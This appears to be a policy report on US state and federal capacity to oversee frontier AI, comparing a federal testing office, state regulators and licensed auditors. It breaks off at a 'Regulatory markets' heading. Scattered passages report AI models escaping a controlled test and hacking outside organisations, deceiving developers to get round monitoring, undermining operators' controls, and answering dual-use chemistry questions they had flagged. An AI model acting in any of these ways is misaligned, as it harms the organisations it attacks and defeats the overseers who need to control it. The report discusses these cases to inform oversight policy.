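# State and federal capacity to oversee frontier AI

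## What overseeing frontier AI involves and who does it now

Only a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. Three US states have passed laws to make those companies account for the dangers of their models: California in 2025, New York in a version its governor finalised in March 2026, and Illinois later in 2026. A federal office also tests the models, by agreement with the companies.

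All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The lawmakers are concerned about catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

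It is hard to tell from outside whether a company has that risk under control. To check for itself, a regulator needs specialists in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and machine learning, computers to run tests on, and access to the model. Illinois would need much the same laboratory and specialists as the federal government, because both would be testing the same model. This is a fixed cost, meaning that it hardly changes with the number of companies or residents a regulator covers. That raises the question of whether each state, the federal government, or the developers, through private auditors, should pay for the laboratory.

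### Five tasks, from filing to testing

The work divides into five tasks, and the technical demands rise roughly in this order:

1. receiving developers' safety frameworks and other filings
2. judging whether the frameworks are any good
3. taking in incident reports and investigating them
4. testing models independently
5. checking the private auditors whom developers hire

Receiving documents is clerical work. The rest is technical oversight, and it takes people who understand the models.

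A safety framework is a developer's published plan for finding and managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 requires it to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company treats a capability as dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using the model inside the company. An official can use a checklist to confirm that all ten are covered. The office doing this check needs a web portal, a lawyer and secure storage for confidential filings, but almost no computing power and no access to the model.

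Judging the plan is much harder. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model gives "significant" help to someone making a pathogen, and reports that its latest model falls below that threshold. A reviewer has to decide whether the threshold is sensible and whether the company's test would have detected a model that crossed it. This requires people who have designed such tests in different fields, because a virologist cannot judge a cybersecurity plan. The review takes little computing, but it requires access to test results and the unredacted framework, since the state laws let developers redact published text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

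The reviewer also needs a standard to judge by, and California has not set one. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but does not prescribe standards for the explanation. The state can seek a fine when a large developer breaks its own framework, so a developer that promises little in its framework has few commitments it could be fined for breaking.

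California's form for reporting AI incidents has four entries: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model. Someone has to read each report promptly, but investigating the incident is engineering work. An investigator has to reconstruct from logs what the model did and which safeguard failed, question the staff who were running it, and sometimes run the model again under the same conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that three federal agencies issued in October 2026 for cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. The practices range from watching for unexpected activity to confirming containment before the agents resume work. To check a company's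 account of those steps, a regulator needs access to the company's systems while the records are fresh.

Independent testing takes the most computing power and the deepest access. Even one test in one subject is a sizeable project. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the federal testing office. Experts curated the questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Many are deliberately ambiguous because the same procedure could yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the set, which would mean collecting and grading about 18,000 answers at one attempt per question. The models were right about half the time, and the best was right about two-thirds of the time. More worrying for a regulator, models that flagged a question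 as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases.

The test questions also have to stay secret. Models learn from widely circulated tests, as Scale's head of policy told FedScoop, so a high score on a familiar test proves little. Biology and cybersecurity each need their own experts and secret questions. To learn before release what a model can do once someone gets around its safeguards, testers need early access to a version without them, which only the developer can provide.

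Checking auditors takes less computing power than that. It comes last because the official has to know the other work well enough to notice when an auditor has done it badly. This means reading the methodology, picking out a weak test and having someone run it again. To do this, the official needs the auditor's full report and working papers, not just a published summary.

### What the three states require

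An amendment in March 2026 brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) closer to California's law, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to Mondaq. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two laws now require identical frameworks and identical transparency reports, which developers publish when they release a model. Large developers must register with New York by 1 January 2027, and the National Law Review reports that the state has already opened its registration portal.

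Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Much of its text matches California's, but it also requires a yearly audit by an outside firm. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to mandate third-party audits for large AI developers.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
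|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Over 10^26 operations; over $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Same | Same |
| Responsible office | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General enforces | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General enforces | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General enforces |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
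| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Task 1: receive filings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Task 2: judge frameworks | No | No express duty, but the state plans reviews | No |
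| Task 3: handle incidents | Must review reports | Receives reports; may write rules on follow-up information | Must review reports |
| Task 4: test models | No | No express duty; a university centre will evaluate systems | No |
| Task 5: check auditors | No audits to check | No audits to check | Receives redacted reports only |
| Main source | California Legislature | Mondaq, National Law Review | Illinois General Assembly |

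California gives developers 15 days from the discovery of a critical safety incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay the deadline by keeping its inquiry open. Where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority, which may well be the police rather than the AI office.

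All three also define an incident narrowly. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the same conditions for New York. Developers may therefore not have to report a near miss to the state, even if an investigator would want to study it.

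California's Office of Emergency Services largely decides what to do with the reports it receives. It must review each one that a developer files, may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and from 2027 must produce an anonymised yearly summary. SB 53 gives the office no power of its own to demand logs or inspect a developer's systems, but it does provide some information that takes little effort to collect. Members of the public can file reports, and developers may not stop safety staff from telling the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. New York and Illinois require similar summaries.

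New York has gone furthest towards judging companies' frameworks, mostly through an institution outside the regulator. The state's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) carries out the RAISE Act and can write regulations under it. The Paypers reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review the frameworks. Neither Mondaq nor the National Law Review lists a requirement for developers to share unreleased models with anyone, so the centre will presumably test public versions or whatever companies choose to share. DIGIT is very new, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported its first full-time hire in September 2026.

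In Illinois, the private auditor sees more than the state does. Developers must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what they publish. The state receives a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and the redactions still apply if officials ask for access. The drafters exempted unredacted reports from public-records requests, so they seem to have expected that the state might receive one, but no provision requires a developer to hand one over. An official who suspects a weak audit therefore starts with less information than the auditor had.

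None of the three laws directs a state office to test a model. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, but the cluster is for research and innovation, and even planning it depends on the legislature providing funds. The states also rely on developers to work out which companies the laws cover, since developers hold the training records behind the 10^26 count. To address this, California's legislators told the state's Department of Technology, which must recommend updates to the definitions each year, to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

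### The federal testing office

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing that the state laws leave out. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as the White House told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the office as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. Its staff also help write guidelines and voluntary standards.

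Developers choose whether to take part in CAISI's testing. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover testing before a model's release, assessment afterwards, and research on capabilities and security. NIST adds that CAISI leads evaluations of both American systems and those of foreign adversaries. But CAISI cannot require developers to give it access to their models, and the agreements give it no authority to fine a company or hold back a release. The states can compel developers to file documents, but they have not given any office the job of testing models.

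Outsiders know little about the terms of the federal work. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by the time of a September report, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISI staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on institutional faith, but outsiders have little else to rely on when the terms of a test are secret.

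### Capture, spillover and preemption

If cost were the only consideration, one laboratory would be enough for the whole country. People who disagree about having only one usually disagree about who would control it, who would benefit from it and whose law would apply.

Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of a group, usually the industry it regulates, over its public purpose. A restaurant inspector who hopes for a job with the town's biggest chain may go easy on its kitchens.

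A spillover is a harm or benefit of one jurisdiction's rules that falls on people outside it, such as polluted water from a badly regulated factory reaching towns downstream. If New York's reviewers find a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, users in Ohio are also safer, even though their state did not contribute to the review.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. States also displace local law. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule, adopted since the start of 2025, on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the subject to the state. Under floor preemption, federal law displaces weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. The federal minimum wage works roughly this way, since a state may set a higher one. President Trump has urged Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflict with his policy, but Congress had stalled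 as of June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI*.

The three states each allow a developer to follow a designated federal standard on incident reporting, if one is adopted, instead of the state's own. California's office may designate a standard only if it is substantially equivalent to the state's requirements or stricter, and Illinois will accept one only if it also requires independent audits.

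## The case for one specialised federal agency

The laws in California, New York and Illinois already leave room for a federal standard on incident reporting. Supporters of a federal agency want Congress to go much further and make Washington the main overseer of frontier developers. At its strongest, their argument runs like this:

1. Few people can test a frontier model or judge a developer's safety plan, and a laboratory is a fixed cost, so the country should build one good one.
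2. A developer trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so a state that makes rules about training makes them for all Americans.
3. The gravest risks, such as engineered pathogens and large cyberattacks, threaten the whole country, and judging them can take classified information that the federal government controls.
4. A company that operates in every state needs one set of rules.

They conclude that Congress should give one specialised federal agency the job of overseeing frontier developers and stop states from writing their own rules on how companies build models.

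The developer OpenAI calls for federal testing in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* because the work takes expertise, resources and access "that no state can fully replicate". A state that wanted its own secret version of Scale AI's chemistry test would have to hire similar chemists, and would learn much the same thing about the same models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes CAISI as the government's primary institution for frontier safety. The company has an obvious interest in who regulates it, but it is asking for binding rules. Writing on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national requirements and promised that the company would keep supporting state bills until Congress acts.

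The security argument depends partly on testers' access to classified information. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A state emergency office would presumably face similar limits. His bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model before release. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

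Some defenders of state power accept part of the case for federal oversight. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican legislator who opposes broad preemption, would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On the same panel, Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination for the job. He suggested a more unified federal structure but wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

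A national agency would also have limits. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that no single country can control what AI systems become capable of, because researchers publish their methods and anyone with the weights can copy a model in seconds. He thinks domestic oversight can make companies within a country more transparent and accountable, but cannot restrain development worldwide. This is a fair warning against promising too much, but it isn't a reason to leave American developers unexamined, and Koonin doesn't treat it as one.

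### Pig pens and training runs

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues for the premise about training in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*. He starts from *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, in which the Supreme Court let stand California's ban on selling pork raised under certain conditions. An Iowa farmer who wanted to sell in California could build new pens for some pigs and raise the rest as before. Californians got the pork they had voted for, and people elsewhere could still buy the old kind.

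Frazier says an AI developer does not have the option of training a separate model for one state. A training run can last several months, and he describes training a second frontier model as a billion-dollar undertaking. The developer would therefore train one model to comply with California's rule and sell it to everyone. People in Ohio would get a model altered or delayed by California legislators, whom they cannot vote out.

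He proposes that Congress govern how companies develop frontier models and that states govern how people use them, for example through laws against deceptive practices and standards for what state agencies buy. In *Who Regulates AI?*, a conversation published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he compares this to car regulation, where California can set its own speed limits but shouldn't redesign everyone's engine.

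This argument works well against a law that dictates training. If a state ordered developers to leave virology papers out of their training data, offering a different model in other states might well require a second training run. Most companies would probably offer a single model everywhere, trained without those papers. A rule about safeguards would be less of a problem, because developers can often change the filters around a finished model without retraining it.

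But the three state frontier laws don't prescribe how models are trained. A company can publish its plans, report incidents and hire an auditor without changing its model. In the a16z conversation, Frazier tentatively includes SB 53 among the laws that would change how AI develops. He also warns that state rules could force companies to alter their training schedules. That is possible, but a delay for paperwork is a much smaller burden than training a second model, and federal paperwork could cause the same delay.

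Frazier also holds that federal inaction doesn't entitle states to act on a national problem. Under this principle, no American government would regulate frontier AI development if Congress did nothing.

### A federal laboratory or a light rulebook

Some people want the federal government to oversee frontier AI so that experts can examine the models properly. Others mainly want companies to face one light set of rules. The two groups can agree on preempting state law but disagree about whether to create a specialised agency.

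Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants a strong federal evaluator. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Bipartisan Sector by Sector AI Regulation Is the Way Forward*, he wants CAISI to create a "regulatory toolbox" of tests and methods and give it to regulators who know their own industries. The Food and Drug Administration could use those tools on a model inside a pacemaker, where a mistake could kill someone, though the same model might be harmless in a video game. CAISI would hire the scarce testers, and the other regulators would use their work instead of each hiring their own.

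The toolbox suits risks that depend on where a company uses a model. It suits catastrophic risk less well, because no industry regulator is clearly responsible when a general-purpose chatbot helps a stranger make a pathogen. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, addressed this in a draft bill in June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with CAISI overseeing the system. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day. The bill would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies build models.

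The White House wants national rules without a new regulator. In March 2026, its framework for AI legislation asked Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards, PYMNTS reported. The framework also said states should not regulate AI development. In June, President Trump ordered agencies to create a voluntary system for testing models before release and expressly ruled out using that system as a basis for mandatory licensing.

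Andreessen Horowitz supported a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the original proposal would have blocked most state AI laws without providing a federal replacement. Americans for Prosperity's *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asked for a temporary moratorium while Congress developed a national framework. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the December panel that he wanted a "harmonized national approach" and not preemption for its own sake.

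None of these proposals needs a new agency. Congress could avoid a patchwork of fifty state rules by passing one short statute, or by blocking state rules without replacing them. Of the four premises, only scarce expertise and national security are reasons to build a federal laboratory. The other two, that developers train a model once and that companies want uniformity, are reasons to have at most one set of rules, and having no rules would also satisfy them.

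A federal laboratory does not require preemption either. CAISI could test a model and share the results with New York and Illinois, and each state could keep enforcing its own law. Trahan has moved some way towards this. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November she outlined a change to the FRONTIER Act, the bill that now contains the pair's safety rules, to preserve more protective state laws.

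The White House's treatment of Utah suggests that it objects to more than conflicting rules. Fiefia's 2026 bill borrowed heavily from California's approach, with much the same thresholds and the same deadline for reporting incidents, and added child-safety plans and a right for whistleblowers to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House opposed the whole bill, which then died in the state Senate. If officials had been worried mainly about inconsistency, they could have asked Utah to drop the additions.

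### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035, with $561 billion coming from extra tax revenue and $39 billion from cheaper government contracts. The association has a stake in the answer because it lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

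CCIA based its tax figure on a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5%, or about $660 billion a year, by 2035. It phased in the gain over the decade and assumed that the Treasury would collect 17.3% of it. CCIA credits the whole gain to preemption, but the 1.5% is the forecast effect of AI itself, as Knowledge at Wharton explains. CCIA's figure would be right only if AI would add nothing to GDP for ten years unless Congress overrode the states. The extra revenue would be about $112 billion if preemption were responsible for a fifth of the gain, and $28 billion if it were responsible for a twentieth.

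To estimate the contract savings, CCIA assumes that AI makes its users 15% more productive and that uniform rules would increase adoption by 20%, though it offers no evidence for the 20%. It multiplies the two to get a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of professional services, and expects competition to make contractors pass the saving on to the government.

CCIA's total has also changed a lot. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the benefit at up to $269 billion. CCIA then cut its assumed productivity gain per worker from 25% to 15%, but its later estimate is more than twice as large because it switched to a method that produced a much larger GDP gain. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, from the think tank Third Way, suggests that AI as a whole could reduce federal debt by roughly $435 billion by 2035. The two measures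 differ somewhat, but CCIA expects more from preemption alone than Third Way expects from AI altogether.

Even if CCIA's estimate were sound, it would be of little use in judging a frontier AI agency. The 131 state laws that CCIA counts as enacted in 2025 cover AI generally, and the savings it estimates come from removing state rules. CCIA does not estimate what a federal testing office would cost or what harm the office might prevent.

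### What would have to be true

The federal case holds only if Congress funds the agency. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*), but an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. A House committee approved Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). As of September, however, none of the bills from the package had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

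The package had been split, so the FRONTIER Act, with its duties on developers and limits on state law, went to a different committee from the bill establishing CAISI. Congress could therefore block state rules before it had paid for federal testers. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* reports that Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected to that sort of sequence at a hearing, saying Congress should not preempt the states while passing nothing itself.

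The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may advance her revised bill without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

The agency would also have to be independent. The Trump administration replaced the Biden-era AI Safety Institute with CAISI without an act of Congress. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but its staff would also need to be free to publish findings that embarrass the White House or a large developer. The secrecy around the August testing framework and the reports of informal White House supervision make it doubtful that they have that freedom now.

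Finally, duplication would have to do more harm than good. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, worries about startups having to comply with many states' rules, but the heavier duties in the frontier laws fall only on large developers. Schruers's example of conflicting laws comes from online safety, where some laws require age checks and others restrict the data needed for them. The frontier laws are much more alike, and a company that reports an incident quickly enough for New York has also met California's longer deadline. Duplicating laboratories across several states would be more expensive, but for now the states are mostly duplicating paperwork.

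## The case for state regulators

A state can make a developer publish a safety plan or report an accident without owning a testing laboratory. Defenders of state regulation build their case on this:

1. Congress has not regulated frontier developers.
2. Disclosure and incident reporting take far less expertise than testing models.
3. The regulated companies are few, and rich enough to comply and to pay for their own oversight.
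4. Several regulators are harder to disable than one.
5. States can try different rules and copy what works.

They conclude that states should go on regulating frontier developers and that Congress should not stop them.

Few people dispute the first premise. Gabriel Weinberg points out in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that Congress has not passed a general privacy law since the internet began. Utah Republican Doug Fiefia says in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* that Congress is so gridlocked that "they can't act". Bailey (2026) says in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that the executive branch hasn't filled the gap, and describes its recent frontier policy as ad hoc deals with no clear standard. The premise could stop being true if the Congress that sits from January 2027 passes a law.

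The simplest duties take little expertise to enforce, as New York's registration rules show. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, a large developer must tell the state who owns it, where it is based and whom to contact, and update the statement at least every two years. The state can fine a company up to $1,000 a day for not complying. It also charges large developers a levy to pay for running the programme. A clerk and a lawyer could handle most of this. Investigating an incident still takes engineers, so the second premise is a stronger argument for having states collect information than for having them investigate.

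The companies are few. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found only three models above the 10^26 threshold in a May 2026 list kept by the research group Epoch AI, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The real number is probably higher, since developers seldom publish how much computing power they used. Weinberg calls the cost of complying "a rounding error" for companies of this size. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, Alan Butler (2025) saw no evidence that AI companies were unable to comply with existing laws. But he was writing about two weeks before SB 53, the first frontier law, took effect, so there was no record yet of companies complying with it.

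### Temporary regulators or permanent ones

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, and the RAISE Act's sponsors created DIGIT to carry out the law. In *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, an announcement carried by EIN Presswire, Hochul describes a "unified benchmark" with California while the federal government lags behind. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, instead stresses that New York has gone beyond California and can go further. The two aims conflict somewhat, because a state that keeps raising its requirements will not match other states for long.

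Fiefia accepts a federal lead on catastrophic risk, but his own bill dealt with it, and he plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session. The two positions are consistent if he regards state law as a stopgap. Keith reports that Fiefia objects to the proposed three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, likewise told NPR that she dislikes a patchwork of state laws and would welcome a strong federal law, but wants states to keep their powers until there is one.

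Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. If it did, he would let federal law override state laws only where the two directly conflicted. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, prefers minimum federal standards that states can exceed. So does Weinberg. He would keep the states involved even if Congress became far more effective, because he thinks independent regulators will come up with ideas that a single one would miss. A strong federal law might satisfy Butler and perhaps Fiefia, but it would not satisfy Weinberg if it displaced the states.

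### More than 1,000 bills and 33 laws

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that fifty states were going in fifty different directions and pointed to 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2026. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) responds by counting laws instead of bills.

State legislators introduced 1,136 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 136, only 26 of which directly regulated AI companies. Hayden found 276 AI laws for 2023 to 2025. Of these, 33 laws in 12 states regulated businesses that develop or use AI. Many of the others dealt with deepfakes, school programmes or the government's own use of AI.

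Other researchers get different totals because they define an AI law differently. *State Lawmakers Pass More Than 200 Tech Policy Laws in 2024*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, counts 107 AI laws in 2024 alone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* counts only laws that affect private developers and deployers, and finds 27 in 14 states from 2023 to 2025, which is close to Hayden's 33. About thirty laws in three years is a reasonable estimate, and most of the bills that alarmed Sacks will probably never become law.

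The total is a poor measure of how hard the laws are to follow, since thirty laws could agree or conflict. Hayden groups the laws by shared concerns, such as transparency and child safety, and acknowledges that their definitions differ, but he does not test whether a company could obey all of them with one set of procedures. He also gives equal weight to a Maryland rule on health coverage and a California law that applies to the whole industry. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, which uses the same figures, acknowledges the worry that a broad law in a state as large as California could become a national standard in practice.

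His figures also stop at the end of 2025. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois has since added its audit law.

Only a small share of state AI legislation concerns frontier AI. Developers worried about a patchwork of state rules on catastrophic risk face three similar statutes.

### Copying before the results are in

Those three laws are similar because legislators copied each other. California's legislature first passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully and placed duties on operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature then passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and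 $30 million for later ones. After Newsom signed the milder SB 53 in September 2025, Hochul's amendments removed New York's ban and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. CSIS finds the same core duties in a Massachusetts bill and in the federal draft of June 2026.

Fiefia and Butler both call the states laboratories of democracy, but New York didn't wait for California's results. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, a month before California's SB 53 took effect. CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as the "minimum common denominator" and links the loss of stronger ones to industry opposition. Congress can learn from the states which rules a governor will sign, but the states don't yet know which rules prevent accidents.

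Colorado's broader AI law, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems, produced even less evidence because it never took effect. Legislators passed it in 2024 and then postponed it. In April 2026 a federal court blocked enforcement after xAI sued (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), and legislators moved to replace the law with a narrower one. A defender of the states could still say that Colorado corrected a mistake before it spread.

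The three states' frontier AI laws will be hard to compare even after several years, because they regulate the same companies. An Illinois audit that made a model safer would protect Californians too, so comparing accidents in the two states would not reveal the benefit. Researchers could study narrower questions, such as whether New York's 72-hour deadline produces less detailed reports than California's 15-day deadline, or how often Illinois auditors find that a company has broken a promise.

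In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier suggests that legislatures set criteria for a law in advance, have university researchers judge the results, and let the law expire unless legislators renew it. He also wants regulators to prove that they have enough staff before a law takes effect. California's privacy agency missed its deadlines for writing rules, and a court delayed enforcement as a result. The frontier laws provide some material for an evaluation through California's yearly incident summaries and the annual reports from New York's office.

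### Three regulators with the same gap

Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, has argued for having several regulators. He told NPR that the ten-year moratorium Congress considered in 2025 would have locked out "anybody with enforcement authority and the will to use it", a prospect he found frightening.

Suppose any regulator has a 20% chance of becoming useless over some period, perhaps through budget cuts or a hostile administration. A country with a single regulator then has a 20% chance of ending up without a working one. With three regulators that fail independently, the chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

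California, New York and Illinois can make up for one another's failures only if those failures are independent. An act of Congress could override all three states' laws at once, and states that copy each other's laws also copy the gaps in them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's SB 53 did not cover the hack. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, called the omission a mistake. The law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The New York and Illinois laws use much the same definitions and would probably miss a similar hack.

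In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants the state to require developers to watch models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger protections to stop models from getting round a developer's own security controls.

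Even with better reporting, California would have learned of the hack only after it happened. An early report might help other developers look for the same weakness. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations. But reporting an incident does not contain the model involved, and none of the three states can order a company to withhold a model.

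### What paperwork can and can't do

Disclosure can still reduce risk indirectly. When a company publishes a safety plan, the state can enforce it, employees can cite it when managers cut corners, and outsiders can criticise it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS adds that a pre-release test covers a model at only one point in time, while the state laws require developers to keep disclosing after release.

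The evidence that publication improves safety is thin. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism. In another rating by the organisation SaferAI, the best company scored 34% for risk management. Outsiders could make these comparisons partly because companies had already published their plans voluntarily, so publication had clearly not been enough to produce good practice. The state laws add penalties for false statements and broken promises. It's plausible that these will make companies more careful, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

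If disclosure works, a few large states can provide much of it for the whole country. Anyone in Ohio can read a safety plan that California made a company publish. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance in other states and abroad. But Ohio's officials would not automatically see confidential incident reports, and would have to rely on California or New York to pass on a warning.

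The rules also have to stay compatible, and future laws may be less similar than the first three. A pending Michigan bill would cover developers based on their spending on computing, with thresholds of $5 million for a single model and $100 million over a year, so a company could be covered without meeting the 10^26 test. New York's financial regulator can add reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature. Fiefia's bill was explicitly designed to fit with federal legislation, according to the newsletter Model Republic, and it would help if other states did the same.

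Identical state laws are cheaper for companies to follow, but they let states test fewer ideas and make it more likely that states will all miss the same incident. Illinois's audit requirement is the largest difference between the three laws so far. It adds one more obligation for developers, but the other two states can learn from its results.

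## The case for private auditors licensed by government

Illinois's audit requirement suggests a third way to pay for technical oversight. Government would license private auditors, and developers would pay them to do most of the technical checking. Neither the state nor the federal government would then need a full testing laboratory.

A licensed auditor could have CAISI's kind of expertise and also a legal right to see a developer's records, which CAISI lacks. The difficulty is that the developer would also be the auditor's customer.

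### Regulatory markets

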